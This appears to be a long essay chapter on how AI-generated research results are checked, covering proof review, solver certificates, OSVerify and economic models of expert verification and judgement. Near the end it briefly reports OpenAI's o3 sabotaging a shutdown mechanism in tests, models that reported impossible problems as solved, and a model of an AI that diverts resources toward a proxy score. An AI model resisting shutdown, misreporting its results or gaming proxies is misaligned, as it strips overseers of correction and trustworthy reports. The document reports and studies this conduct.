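*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) describes in detail what it took to check one AI-generated result that had no Lean proof. AdaBoost is a method for combining many weak prediction rules into a strong one. It gives each training example a weight, picks the rule that does best on the weighted examples, raises the weights of the examples that rule got wrong, and repeats. In 2012 three researchers asked whether the weights always settle into a repeating cycle, and Wang's counterexample shows that they do not always do so.

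It joins two small learning problems, and AdaBoost works on one at a time. Each turn shrinks the distance between that problem's weights and a certain pattern, to about 31% of what it was for the first problem and about 45% for the second. AdaBoost always works on whichever problem is further from the pattern, so in the long run the first gets about 40.26% of the turns. Wang proves that the exact share is irrational. If the weights settled into a repeating cycle, the share would be a ratio of whole numbers, such as 4 turns in every 10, so they never do.

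The construction took about two weeks and more than a hundred prompts. GPT-5.4 Pro attempted the proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 read the attempts in fresh conversations, criticised them and suggested directions. Wang chose among the suggestions and, after several attempts to prove that the weights always cycle, told GPT-5.4 Pro to look for a counterexample instead.

Checking the result took more than another month, mainly because the models' explanations had gaps and ambiguities. Wang calls the review "extremely tedious". Asking the models to criticise their own solution removed some false claims but missed other errors. The paper gives the human work in weeks, not hours, so it doesn't show exactly how much more effort the checking took. Wang still considers it far less work than finding the proof unaided, since the question had been open for nearly 15 years.

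Two programs do part of the checking. One confirms 16 finite statements in the proof using exact fractions, so rounding can't cause errors. The other repeats the main inequalities with different algebra software. But both follow the same specification and share some code, so a mistake in the specification would affect both. Wang therefore lists each of the 16 statements next to the step of the proof that uses it, so readers can compare them.

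Newer models later made the result easier to check. The first version of the counterexample needed 10³⁰ training examples. Conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reduced this to 2,500 and halved the number of regions to examine in the proof. If Wang had been able to simplify the proof before reviewing it, the review might have been much shorter.

### Four runs that agreed on a wrong answer

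*KAYROS* (Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, built with extensive help from AI, that plans delivery routes when travel times change during the day. The problem includes choosing when to leave. In the paper's introductory example, a van that leaves two hours later avoids two hours of waiting and returns at the same time, so the trip takes six hours instead of eight.

A separate program, the reference checker, recalculates the duration of every published route. It can confirm that a route is possible and how long it takes, but it can't rule out a better one. For that, the project relies on what it calls certificates, issuing one when four runs of the solver, with different starting points and settings, complete their search and find the same best solution.

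The project has published wrong certificates twice. The first time, the solver had replaced sudden jumps in travel time with very steep slopes, which interacted badly with its numerical tolerances. A simpler search method then beat 43 of the supposedly best solutions. The team retracted all 160 certificates for that set of problems and rewrote how the solver handles jumps.

The second error was harder to notice. At some points a partly planned route can have several possible durations, depending on when the vehicle left. The solver should have used the shortest but checked only one. When that one was too long, it discarded routes that would have improved the solution. All four runs had this error, so they produced the same wrong certificate. Again, a different search method exposed the error by finding a better route.

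After repairing the solver, the team ran it again on 1,352 problems. The repaired solver reproduced 466 of 468 earlier certificates, and the team withdrew the other two. The fault had therefore affected few results, but the solver could still have other faults that all four runs share. Comparison with other people's work is better evidence that the certificates are correct. On one well-known set of problems, 103 of the project's 114 certificates match published optimal values, and none contradicts a published optimal value.

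### Checkers with the same blind spots

Suppose a checker passes 20 of every 100 wrong answers. If a second, equally good checker makes its mistakes independently, it will pass a fifth of those 20, or 4. Now suppose that 10 of the 100 wrong answers contain a kind of error that neither checker can detect, and that each checker independently misses one in nine of the other 90. Each still passes 20 in 100 by itself, but together they pass about 11.

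| Number of checkers | Wrong answers that pass, independent checkers | Wrong answers that pass, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

If *s* is the share of errors that no checker can see, and each checker independently misses a share *m* of the rest, then *n* checkers pass a share

*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ⁿ

Adding checkers reduces only the second term. It can also do harm, because every checker rejects some correct answers. If two independent checkers each reject 5% of correct answers, and either can reject an answer alone, together they reject almost 10%.

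An AI that checks its own answer is likely to have the same blind spots as when it generated it. Another model may share some of them if its developers trained it on similar material. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked one model to judge the same solutions up to 64 times and rejected a solution if enough of the judgements went against it. The share of wrong solutions rejected rose at first and then levelled off, as it would if the remaining errors were ones that the model usually misses.

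They also report an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers missed the error, as did 12 rounds of AI review using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. If each AI round had an independent 30% chance of catching it, all 12 would miss it only about 1.4% of the time, so the error was probably hard for both models to detect. But this is a single case that drew attention because so many reviews had missed the error, so it can't be used to estimate how often models share blind spots. To measure that, researchers could give several models the same set of known errors and compare how often all the models miss the same error with how often they would if their misses were independent.

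### AI reviewers that propose errors and test them

The Manin error came to light through OSVerify, a system that Nie and colleagues designed to reduce the number of wrong solutions that experts have to read. It relies on the idea that finding an error in a long proof is harder than judging whether a suggested error is real. It works in three steps:

- It splits a solution into halves and then quarters, and asks a model to look for errors in each part and in the whole. The model always has the full solution available.
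- For each suggested error, it asks a model 16 times whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
- It rejects the solution if, for any one error, the share of "serious" verdicts reaches a threshold.

The threshold determines how the system balances rejecting correct solutions against letting wrong ones through. Nie and colleagues set a maximum false rejection rate, because correct solutions to hard problems are rare and discarding one is a serious loss. Within that limit, they try to reject as many wrong solutions as possible. Anything the system doesn't reject goes to a human expert.

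They compared OSVerify with the simpler method of having the model vote 16 times on the whole solution. The table gives the results for the model gpt-oss-120b when at most 5% of correct solutions may be rejected.

| Test problems | Wrong solutions that reach the expert, voting | The same, OSVerify | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| University competition | 61.6% | 29.6% | 52% |
| Competition problems with expert marking | 30.8% | 15.3% | 50% |
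| Research-level | 64.1% | 42.0% | 34% |

The average reduction was 46%, and further training of the model that judges the errors raised it to 57%. In the same comparison with another model, GPT-5 mini, the average reduction was about 35%.

If *p* is the share of solutions that are correct, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the number of solutions an expert reads for each correct one that gets through is

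1 + (1 − *p*)*a* / (*p*(1 − *r*))

If 5% of solutions were correct, OSVerify would cut this number from 13.3 to 6.9 on the university competition problems and from 13.8 to 9.4 on the research-level problems. The expert would still spend most of their time on wrong solutions.

Nie and colleagues deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the AI to solve. Stronger models may do better. The thresholds look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers chose them using the same solutions on which they measured the results. Someone facing new problems would have to set a threshold in advance and might lose more than 5% of the correct solutions.

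With stronger models, OSVerify found mathematical errors in all 11 OpenAI preprints it checked. Experts confirmed the errors, which OpenAI's internal models had missed, so one AI system can find errors that another overlooks. The main conclusions of all 11 preprints still held after revision. This is consistent with Sutherland's expectation that most of OpenAI's results are correct or fixable, though 11 papers on central problems may not be typical.

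### Work that remains for experts

When a mathematical result has a Lean proof, machines now do much of the checking, and a specialist adds almost nothing by rereading steps that Lean's kernel has accepted. The share of results without Lean proofs may shrink quickly, since OpenAI needed only 17 hours to formalise and verify its Navier–Stokes solution.

Experts still have to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, compare the formal proof with the paper, find out whether the result is new, and explain it. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". For centuries, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, but with machine checking they can now accept a proof that nobody understands yet.

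Where no proof checker applies, experts do more of the checking themselves. The KAYROS team needs search methods that differ from its solver, because only a better route can conclusively expose a false claim. People have to design those methods and decide how different they need to be. In medicine, no set of agreed rules determines whether a patient has cancer, so researchers in the Swedish breast-screening trial had to wait for later diagnoses to find out what its readers had missed.

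AI reviewers can reduce this work, but they depend on earlier expert checking. Nie and colleagues used reference answers to train the model that judges errors and tested it on solutions already known to be right or wrong, some of which experts had marked step by step. Such material is scarce in fields where experts often disagree about the right answer, so it is harder to train an AI reviewer there and harder to measure how often it accepts wrong solutions.

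## Choosing the problem, setting the standard and answering for the result

Someone with an AI system and a proof checker could prove thousands of new theorems about sums of even numbers, and hardly anybody would want them. The checker can establish that each proof is correct, but deciding whether a result is worth having takes judgement about what people want and stand to lose.

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) divide a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction gives the probability of each possible state of the world, such as a mass in a patient's liver being malignant. Judgement determines how good or bad each action would be in each state. The economists treat AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, and they assume that only people can judge.

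### Same probability, opposite choice

In one of their examples, a bank must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI gives a $100 payment a 5% chance of being fraudulent. The bank earns $2 by approving a genuine payment and loses $100 by approving a fraudulent one. Approving would therefore lose the bank $3.10 on average (0.95 × $2 − 0.05 × $100 = −$3.10), so it should refuse if refusing costs nothing.

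A manager then points out that people whose genuine payments are refused often switch to another card, which costs the bank an average of $10 for each such refusal. The chance of fraud is still 5%, but refusing now loses 0.95 × $10 = $9.50 on average, so the bank should approve the payment.

If *p* is the chance of fraud, *G* the gain from a genuine payment, *L* the loss from a fraudulent one and *K* the cost of refusing a genuine customer, the bank should approve when

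(1 − *p*)(*G* + *K*) > *pL*

Increasing *K* from zero to $10 raises the highest acceptable chance of fraud from about 2% to almost 11%. The AI's estimate was right, so checking it would not have revealed the mistake.

The two parts are less distinct than the account suggests. A model could estimate the $10 from records of customers who left, which would make that figure a prediction. It is harder to see how the bank could use records to decide how much it should care about embarrassing a customer who will stay anyway.

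### Which judgements become more valuable

Working out payoffs takes time. A doctor who doesn't know which of two diseases a patient has may need to think through the treatment of both, and some of that thought will be wasted. If an AI identifies the disease, the doctor can concentrate on one. In the 2019 model, better prediction therefore often makes judgement more valuable. But prediction and judgement become substitutes for someone who judges so quickly that they would think through both diseases anyway.

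Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) show in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that better prediction also changes what an expert should look for. Suppose a company can keep its old product for a profit of 3, or launch a new one that earns 8 if demand is high and loses 6 if demand is low. High and low demand are equally likely, so a launch earns 1 on average. An expert may notice a hidden benefit that would add 7 to the profit from a successful launch, or a hidden cost that would subtract 7 from it.

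| What the expert notices | Best choice without a forecast | Best choice when an AI reliably forecasts high demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Old product (3 against 1) | Launch (8 against 3) |
| Hidden benefit | Launch (4.5 against 3) | Launch (15 against 3) |
| Hidden cost | Old product (3 against −2.5) | Old product (3 against 1) |

Without a forecast, the company takes the safe option, and only learning of the hidden benefit would change its choice, whereas with the forecast it launches unless it learns of the hidden cost. As predictions improve and people act on them more boldly, experts who can spot reasons to hold back become more valuable, and those who spot reasons to take a risk become less so.

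### A tool for people who know what to try next

Payoffs are only part of what experts judge, because somebody also has to notice that a problem is worth working on. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, add this to a model of work that people improve step by step, such as designing a product. The title comes from Steve Jobs, who called the computer a bicycle for the mind. The model separates three abilities:

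- implementation skill, which determines how well a person's effort turns into a successful improvement
- opportunity judgement, the chance that the person spots another improvement worth trying
- payoff judgement, the chance that the person knows how to make use of a success

A cognitive tool, such as design software or an AI system, makes a given amount of effort more likely to succeed or less burdensome. It also makes extra effort less worthwhile, so people put less effort into each improvement but gain more from it.

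Such a tool replaces implementation skill and makes opportunity judgement, the ability to spot improvements, more valuable. Suppose a person spots the next improvement with probability γ and stops the first time nothing comes to mind. The average number of improvements is then γ/(1 − γ), which is 4 for someone with γ = 0.8 and 1 for someone with γ = 0.5. If a tool raises the net gain from each improvement from 10 to 15, it adds an average of 20 to the first person's total gain and 5 to the second's.

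This calculation assumes that the tool never suggests what to try. A chatbot that lists ten possible improvements might help the second person more.

A tool complements payoff judgement only if people still succeed at least as often when they use it. Suppose a success is worth 100 to someone who can make full use of it, and an AI saves effort worth 15. If that person also tries less hard, and their success rate falls from 60% to 50%, the tool is worth −10 + 15 = 5 to them. Someone who can use only a fifth of their successes loses just 2 from the same fall, so the tool is worth 13 to them. This could happen in practice, since people in experiments have put in less effort as their AI improved.

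### What the model implies for pay

To study inequality, Agrawal and colleagues choose simple formulas in which each improvement brings a net gain of

*Ks* + θ/*s*

where *s* is implementation skill, θ is the quality of the tool, and *K* depends on payoff judgement and on how much an improvement is worth. Take *K* = 40, and suppose a tool with θ = 8 arrives. A skilled worker with *s* = 1 goes from 40 to 48 per improvement, while a less skilled one with *s* = 0.5 goes from 20 to 36. The gap between them shrinks from 20 to 12.

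If two workers are equally skilled (*s* = 1) but one spots one improvement and the other spots two, they produce 40 and 80 without the tool and 48 and 96 with it. The gap between them therefore grows from 40 to 48.

In the model, if workers differ much more in skill than in opportunity judgement, wage inequality falls at first and then rises once the tool is good enough. If they differ only in opportunity judgement, inequality rises from the start.

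Agrawal and colleagues think this could explain why computers widened pay gaps while several studies found that AI helped less experienced call-centre staff and programmers most. They also cite an experiment at a university debating competition, where AI made the weaker debaters' arguments clearer and improved the stronger debaters' refutations and credibility. These findings fit the model but barely test it, because the debating study did not measure skill and judgement separately, and the model allows inequality to fall first and rise later, so it would fit either a narrowing or a widening gap.

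In the model, better tools could also make full automation less attractive. An automated system relies on judgements specified in advance, while a person can adapt to the case and gains more from adapting when the tool is better. But this comparison assumes that only the person's tool improves. If the same advance in AI also improves the automated system, automation could become more attractive.

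### Two research questions and two rejections

AI research is a good place to look for gaps in AI agents' judgement, because the agents now doing it are strong at implementation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. They then asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was meant for.

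Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing credit. The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result. People stepped in only to supply things like passwords, fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments.

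The reviewers still rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the writing hard to follow and the choice of data and experiments poorly justified. The agents had relied on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". A reader could reproduce the results of every experiment, but those results would not answer the question.

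The problem was that the agents gave up their first ideas after small, weak tests, even though both reviewers said these ideas resembled the reviewers' own. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one, although it had about 110 hours left. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

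The agents also had criticism to work with. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found most serious, but listed them among minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but this doesn't show that it can recognise good research, because none of the papers it reviewed were good.

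Two questions and five runs, including two early trials, show that this kind of failure happens but not how often. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to submit something, so they could not simply report that they had found no answer. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, so a fault in the original set-up is a less likely explanation. Developers have since released stronger models.

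Kirgis and colleagues had also asked collaborators for predictions, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents got past nearly all the errors they hit, which is a reason for some caution about expert opinion on what AI can't yet do, too.

People had chosen both research questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent can find a good question by itself. It tested the smaller choices that follow, such as how much evidence is enough and when to start again.

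### Who found the enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic claimed a discovery in which its agents had more freedom to choose. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the company's biologists had asked Claude to search a DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 to examine further. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement looks like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that people gave the initial instructions and ran the laboratory experiments, while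 the agents decided which leads to pursue.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years but had not published their work. They had used Claude regularly for three of those years and shared key findings with it. Mestre says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that he is concerned Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the system.

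Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme but claims to have recognised the pattern beside it, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*. Mestre says his group had also found the pattern, more than a year earlier. NDTV adds that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

If Claude worked independently, the Copenhagen research supports its choice, because specialists had already thought the same enzymes worth years of study. If Claude learned from Mestre's material, his group made the important choice and the agents repeated it. Rerunning the search with an Anthropic model trained before Mestre shared his results would help show which happened, but a model that old might be too weak for the task.

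Even by Anthropic's account, people chose the family of enzymes and the database. People also have to decide what to do with the finding, since nobody yet knows what the system does and the results have not been peer reviewed. But by asking for "interesting" examples, Anthropic's biologists let the model set much of the standard, whereas the bank in the earlier example had its fraud model estimate only the probability.

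### Learning what people want

The assumption that only people can judge looks weaker than it did in 2019. In both cases, the agents proposed or selected leads that specialists had independently thought worth pursuing, unless Mestre's suspicion about the enzymes is right.

In their 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe one way machines could take over judgement. When a person overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the decision becomes data, and after enough such decisions the machine may predict the cost by itself. If the bank's managers approve payments with up to a 10.7% chance of fraud and refuse the rest, a model can infer, without a written figure, that they put the cost of refusing a genuine customer at about $10.

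Agrawal and colleagues name several limits on this kind of learning. Some decisions are too rare to provide enough examples, and privacy rules keep others out of the data. Managers who expect the model to replace them have a reason to train it badly. Even a model that learns successfully may learn the managers' biases along with their good sense.

Another reply is that predicting what people want does not give a machine the authority to set the aim. Suppose the bank's board decides to cut fraud even if this annoys more customers. A model trained on past decisions will keep applying the old policy until somebody updates it. The model might have predicted the board's decision, but the policy changes because the board is entitled to change it. The board, the customers and the regulator may also want different things, and somebody must still choose between them even if a model predicts perfectly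 what each wants.

The reply protects less expert work than it may seem to, because the person with the authority to set the aim is often not an expert. A client decides how far a floor may sag, and a patient decides whether to have an operation. The engineer or doctor explains what each choice would mean, and AI can help with that too. A research funder could likewise ask an AI for ten promising problems and pick one. The funder would still choose, but experts would no longer draw up the list.

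### Signing without deciding

Someone with formal authority may also have good reason not to use it. In Agrawal and colleagues' 2018 model, the reason is limited attention. Suppose a manager is responsible for ten kinds of decision that a machine recommends. The hidden costs at stake are 100 for each of four kinds and 20 for each of the other six. A manager who watches all ten catches 30% of the costs and saves 0.3 × 520 = 156. One who watches only the four important kinds catches 70% of the costs in those four and saves 0.7 × 400 = 280. The second manager does better, but the machine then in effect decides the other six, including cases the manager could have improved.

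The manager may still have to sign for all ten. The law can require a named professional to approve a piece of work, and an insurer can make this a condition of cover, whether or not approval makes the work more accurate. An injured client can then pursue the person who signed, who, unlike an AI system, can pay damages or lose a licence.

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each written filing made for a client. By presenting the filing to the court, the lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it.

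In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a filing, which cited court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading any of the cited decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, in part because they had stood by the fake decisions after the court questioned them. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held the lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they filed.

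LoDuca's signature was supposed to be a check under the rule, but it was a formality. Looking up the decisions in a legal database would have exposed the problem.

The threat of liability can make a signer check properly, but only if the liability is large enough. Suppose 2% of AI-written documents contain an error that costs the client $50,000. An hour of checking costs $300 and catches 90% of these errors, so it prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $50,000 = $900 per document. A signer who pays for every error will check. If only one error in ten leads to a claim, checking saves the signer an average of $90, which is less than the $300 it costs, so it is cheaper to sign without reading.

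Now suppose the AI improves until only one document in a thousand is wrong. Checking a document then prevents an average loss of $45, which doesn't justify spending $300 even if the signer pays for every error. A required signature would still settle who bears the loss, much as an insurance policy does, but it wouldn't be evidence that anyone had read the document.

A signature can represent real checking only if the signer has enough time and information to find errors and is free to refuse. Time is the easiest of these to measure. An engineer who signs 200 AI-produced designs in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The number of refusals is a poor measure of how carefully the engineer checks, because it could be low either because the AI is accurate or because the engineer is careless. An employer could learn more by including some designs with known faults and,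 before anyone builds from them, counting how many the engineer signs.

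## Expert checking as a scarce resource

An engineer who signs 200 AI-produced designs in a day can't check them all properly. Catalini and colleagues expect a similar shortage of checking across the economy. In their model, income shifts from people who produce work to those who can check it and pay if it fails.

### Two costs and the gap between them

The model places all tasks on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how hard they are to automate. In its simplest version, the cost of having a machine do task *i* is

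*A*(*i*) = *i* / *K*

where *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. Firms automate a task when this cost is less than *w*, the wage of a person who could do it. That covers a share *wK* of all tasks, so doubling *K* doubles the range of work that machines do, until they can do everything.

The cost of checking the result is

*C*(*i*) = *w* × *t*(*i*) / *S*

where *t* is the feedback delay, or how long a mistake takes to show, and *S* is the checker's experience. A compiler reports some programming errors within milliseconds, while an investor may need years to find out whether a start-up was worth backing. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome without waiting for it. A firm can afford a check that costs less than *B*, the most it will pay to check that task.

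Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as

Δ*m* = share of tasks that machines can do cheaply − share of tasks that people can afford to check

The economists expect the gap to widen because companies can raise *K* by buying more computers, while *S* grows only as people gain experience. Hiring better checkers may not help. If an expert who works twice as fast charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more, a problem the economists call "verification cost disease". A firm could hire someone cheaper instead, unless only the expert can spot the errors.

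The two conditions together divide work into four regimes. The last two columns of the table use invented numbers to show how 100 kinds of task might fall into these regimes before and after automation gets cheaper.

| Regime | Cheap to automate | Affordable to check | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | A few lines of code that a programmer can read and run | 30 | 45 |
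| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A program too long for anyone to audit | 10 | 35 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Mending a leaking pipe in an old house | 30 | 15 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Deciding which new company to back | 30 | 5 |

Before the change, machines can do 40 kinds of task cheaply and people can afford to check 60, so the gap is minus 20 percentage points. Yet firms can already automate 10 kinds that they can't afford to check. A negative gap therefore doesn't guarantee safety, because tasks that only people can do offset the risky ones. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and locate the danger in the runaway risk regime itself.

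They call the safe regime's share of all tasks the "verifiable share". In the example, it rises from 30% to 45%, but the safe regime's share of the work that machines can do cheaply falls from 75% to 56%. Society gets more checked machine work, but also much more unchecked machine work. Whether people end up better or worse off depends on how much harm the unchecked work does.

### Why firms release work they haven't checked

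A firm may find it cheapest to use AI without checking its work, even when this costs society more. Suppose a person can do a job faultlessly for $100. An AI can do it for $1 but gets 5% of jobs wrong, and checking for errors costs $150 per job. Each error does $3,000 of harm, mostly to other people, and the firm pays a fifth of it. Unchecked AI then costs the firm an average of $31 per job, which is less than hiring the person or checking the AI's work. But it costs society an average of $151 per job, compared with $100 for the person.

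| Option | Cost to the firm | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A person does the job | $100 | $100 |
| AI, unchecked | $31 | $151 |
| AI, checked, with errors redone by hand | $156 | $156 |

The firm releases the AI's work unchecked, although society as a whole would be better off if a person did the job. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would have a person do the job instead.

If each error did only $1,000 of harm, however, the total cost to everyone of unchecked AI would be $51 per job, about half the cost of having a person do it. Checking would still be too expensive, so the task would still count as runaway risk, but releasing the work unchecked would be the best choice. Firms that do so in this regime are therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

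Catalini and colleagues call the harm that faulty work does to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work can look good until the mistake shows. They add that when a firm develops better checking tools, its competitors also benefit, so each firm has too little reason to invest in them. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would make firms pay for more of the harm. Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to respond by selling guaranteed results instead of software, and those that can judge the risks well enough to insure them will have an advantage.

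Even without such rules, firms have some reason to check. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an owner whose AI diverts resources to improve a proxy score. If the owner buys an amount *s* of verification, the weight the AI gives to that score falls by a factor of e^(−*s*). The first unit of verification reduces the weight to 37% of its original level, and the second reduces it to 14%. The cost rises with the square of *s*, so a small amount of verification costs almost nothing, and an owner who is losing resources this way will always buy some. But owners in the model treat prices and risk as outside their control, so they check to protect themselves and may do too little to protect everyone else.

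Some firms already leave much of their work unchecked by people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, almost a third of pull requests had no human review by April 2026.

### Weak points in the argument

The claim that automation gets cheaper is the easiest to accept, given examples such as Bun's translation into Rust, but the claims about checking are much less certain.

The formula for checking cost multiplies the checker's wage by the whole feedback delay. But an engineer who spends two days checking a bridge design doesn't charge for the 30 years in which a fault might appear. Catalini and colleagues reply that the engineer remains liable throughout. However, the cost of that liability depends on the probability and cost of a failure. If one bridge in 10,000 fails and each failure costs $50 million, the expected loss is $5,000 per bridge, whether the failures come after three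 years or thirty (ignoring interest). Long delays do make it hard to learn how often designs fail and which checks would have caught the faults.

Tools can also reduce the expert effort that checking takes. Proof checkers and AI-supported breast screening have done so, and Ma's blueprints might do the same for scientific papers. Catalini and colleagues themselves say that people can verify some results, such as mathematical proofs and protein structures, without understanding how the AI found them.

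Their definitions partly hide this progress. Once a machine can measure something, such as whether a program passes a test, they count checking it as execution rather than verification. The only checking left in their model is therefore the kind that needs people. This makes human checking scarce almost by definition, but it doesn't show how much work that checking will involve.

AI reviewers do not solve the problem either. In the model, the cost of an AI check falls towards zero as computing grows, but an AI reviewer shares the blind spots of the system that produced the work. The model represents this with a penalty "much greater than 1" on the rate at which systems drift from what people want. Shared errors are real, but nobody knows how large the penalty should be, and it probably differs a lot between a test suite and a chatbot asked for its opinion.

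Whether unchecked work matters also depends on how reliable it is. The model gives the total harm as

*X* = (1 − τ)(1 − *s*)*L*

where *L* is the amount of machine work, *s* is now the share of it that people can verify, and τ measures how well the machines do what people intend. If the machines were perfect (τ = 1), unchecked work would do no harm. In the long run, τ settles at

τ = *T* / (*T* + ηΔ*m*)

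where *T* is the share of human time spent steering and checking machines, Δ*m* is the gap when positive, and η measures how quickly a given gap makes the machines drift. Take *T* = 0.1 and a gap of 0.4. If η = 1, τ falls to 0.2, and 1,000 units of machine work with half of it unchecked do 400 units of harm. If η = 0.01, τ stays at about 0.96 and the harm is about 20 units. The model can therefore produce a disaster or a nuisance, depending on a number that Catalini and colleagues do not estimate.

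As evidence of drift, the paper cites tests in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 7. The tests show that a capable model can act against its users' wishes, but not that this becomes more common when people can check a smaller share of all tasks, as the equation assumes.

The core model also takes the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing as given. It shows what would follow if the two costs diverged but doesn't measure whether they have. In *Import AI 447*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the paper fun but asks whether parts of it are "theory slop", meaning economic theory included more for show than for support. He suspects that AI wrote some of those parts, though he has no way of knowing. The paper thanks four chatbots for "scalable execution" and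 credits its human authors with "intent and verification". The equations could be right however they were produced, but the central result, that the range of machine work grows with computing, comes directly from dividing the cost of automation by *K*.

### Experts who handle the exceptions

Experts can be valuable without checking everything. In many firms, less experienced staff handle routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve to experts. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models how AI affects such firms.

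In their model, people have equal time but different amounts of knowledge, and a person solves a problem if their knowledge exceeds its difficulty. Someone who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, but answering takes that person's time. The most knowledgeable people therefore leave routine work to others and specialise in exceptions.

AI then supplies agents that all have the same level of knowledge. The effect on people depends on how high that level is and on whether the agents can do the work themselves or only advise.

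| Kind of AI | How work changes | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone, knows as much as routine staff | Top experts support AI agents, and some routine staff become problem-solvers | The most knowledgeable gain and the least knowledgeable lose |
| Works alone, knows as much as problem-solvers | The least knowledgeable ask AI for help, and the weaker problem-solvers return to routine work | Both the most and the least knowledgeable gain |
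| Only advises | People still do the routine work | The least knowledgeable gain most |

With the weaker kind of autonomous AI, the least knowledgeable staff compete with AI agents for routine work and can no longer get help from the best experts. An AI that only advises is less useful to top experts because it competes with them at giving advice and can't take over their routine work. A rule against autonomous AI would therefore favour the least knowledgeable staff but reduce total output.

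An expert's position depends on how many more problems they can solve than the AI. Suppose an expert can answer 80 questions a week, and the AI sends them only the problems it can't solve. The table compares an expert who can solve 95% of all problems with one who can solve 99%. Both can solve everything the AI can. The numbers are again invented.

| AI solves alone | Problems one expert covers in a week | Solved by the 95% expert | Solved by the 99% expert |
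|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 60 | 76 |
| 90% | 800 | 40 | 72 |
| 94% | 1,333 | 13 | 67 |
| 95% | 1,600 | 0 | 64 |

As the AI improves, each expert can cover more work, but a larger share of the problems it passes on are too hard for the expert too. An expert whose skill the AI matches no longer contributes, while one who is still well ahead of it can solve most of the problems that arrive. Catalini and colleagues similarly expect the value of checking to concentrate in a shrinking group of top experts.

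Ide and Talamàs's model assumes that an agent asks for help when it can't solve a problem. Real systems often don't. Yang and Wang's models, for example, identified a problem as impossible but still reported it as solved. If the AI in the table solves 90% of 800 problems without flagging the wrong answers, the expert has to inspect all 800 instead of 80. At half an hour each, that takes ten working weeks instead of one. AI makes a good expert more productive when it flags the problems it can't solve. Otherwise, it creates the shortage of checking that Catalini and colleagues predict.

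### Evidence from pay and hiring

If checking has become scarce, employers should be paying more for people who are good at it. Neither Catalini and colleagues nor Ide and Talamàs measure whether they do. A suitable study would compare people who mostly review work with equally experienced people who mostly produce it, and follow their pay as AI use grows. Rising pay for senior staff in general would be weaker evidence, since they also deal with clients and manage people.

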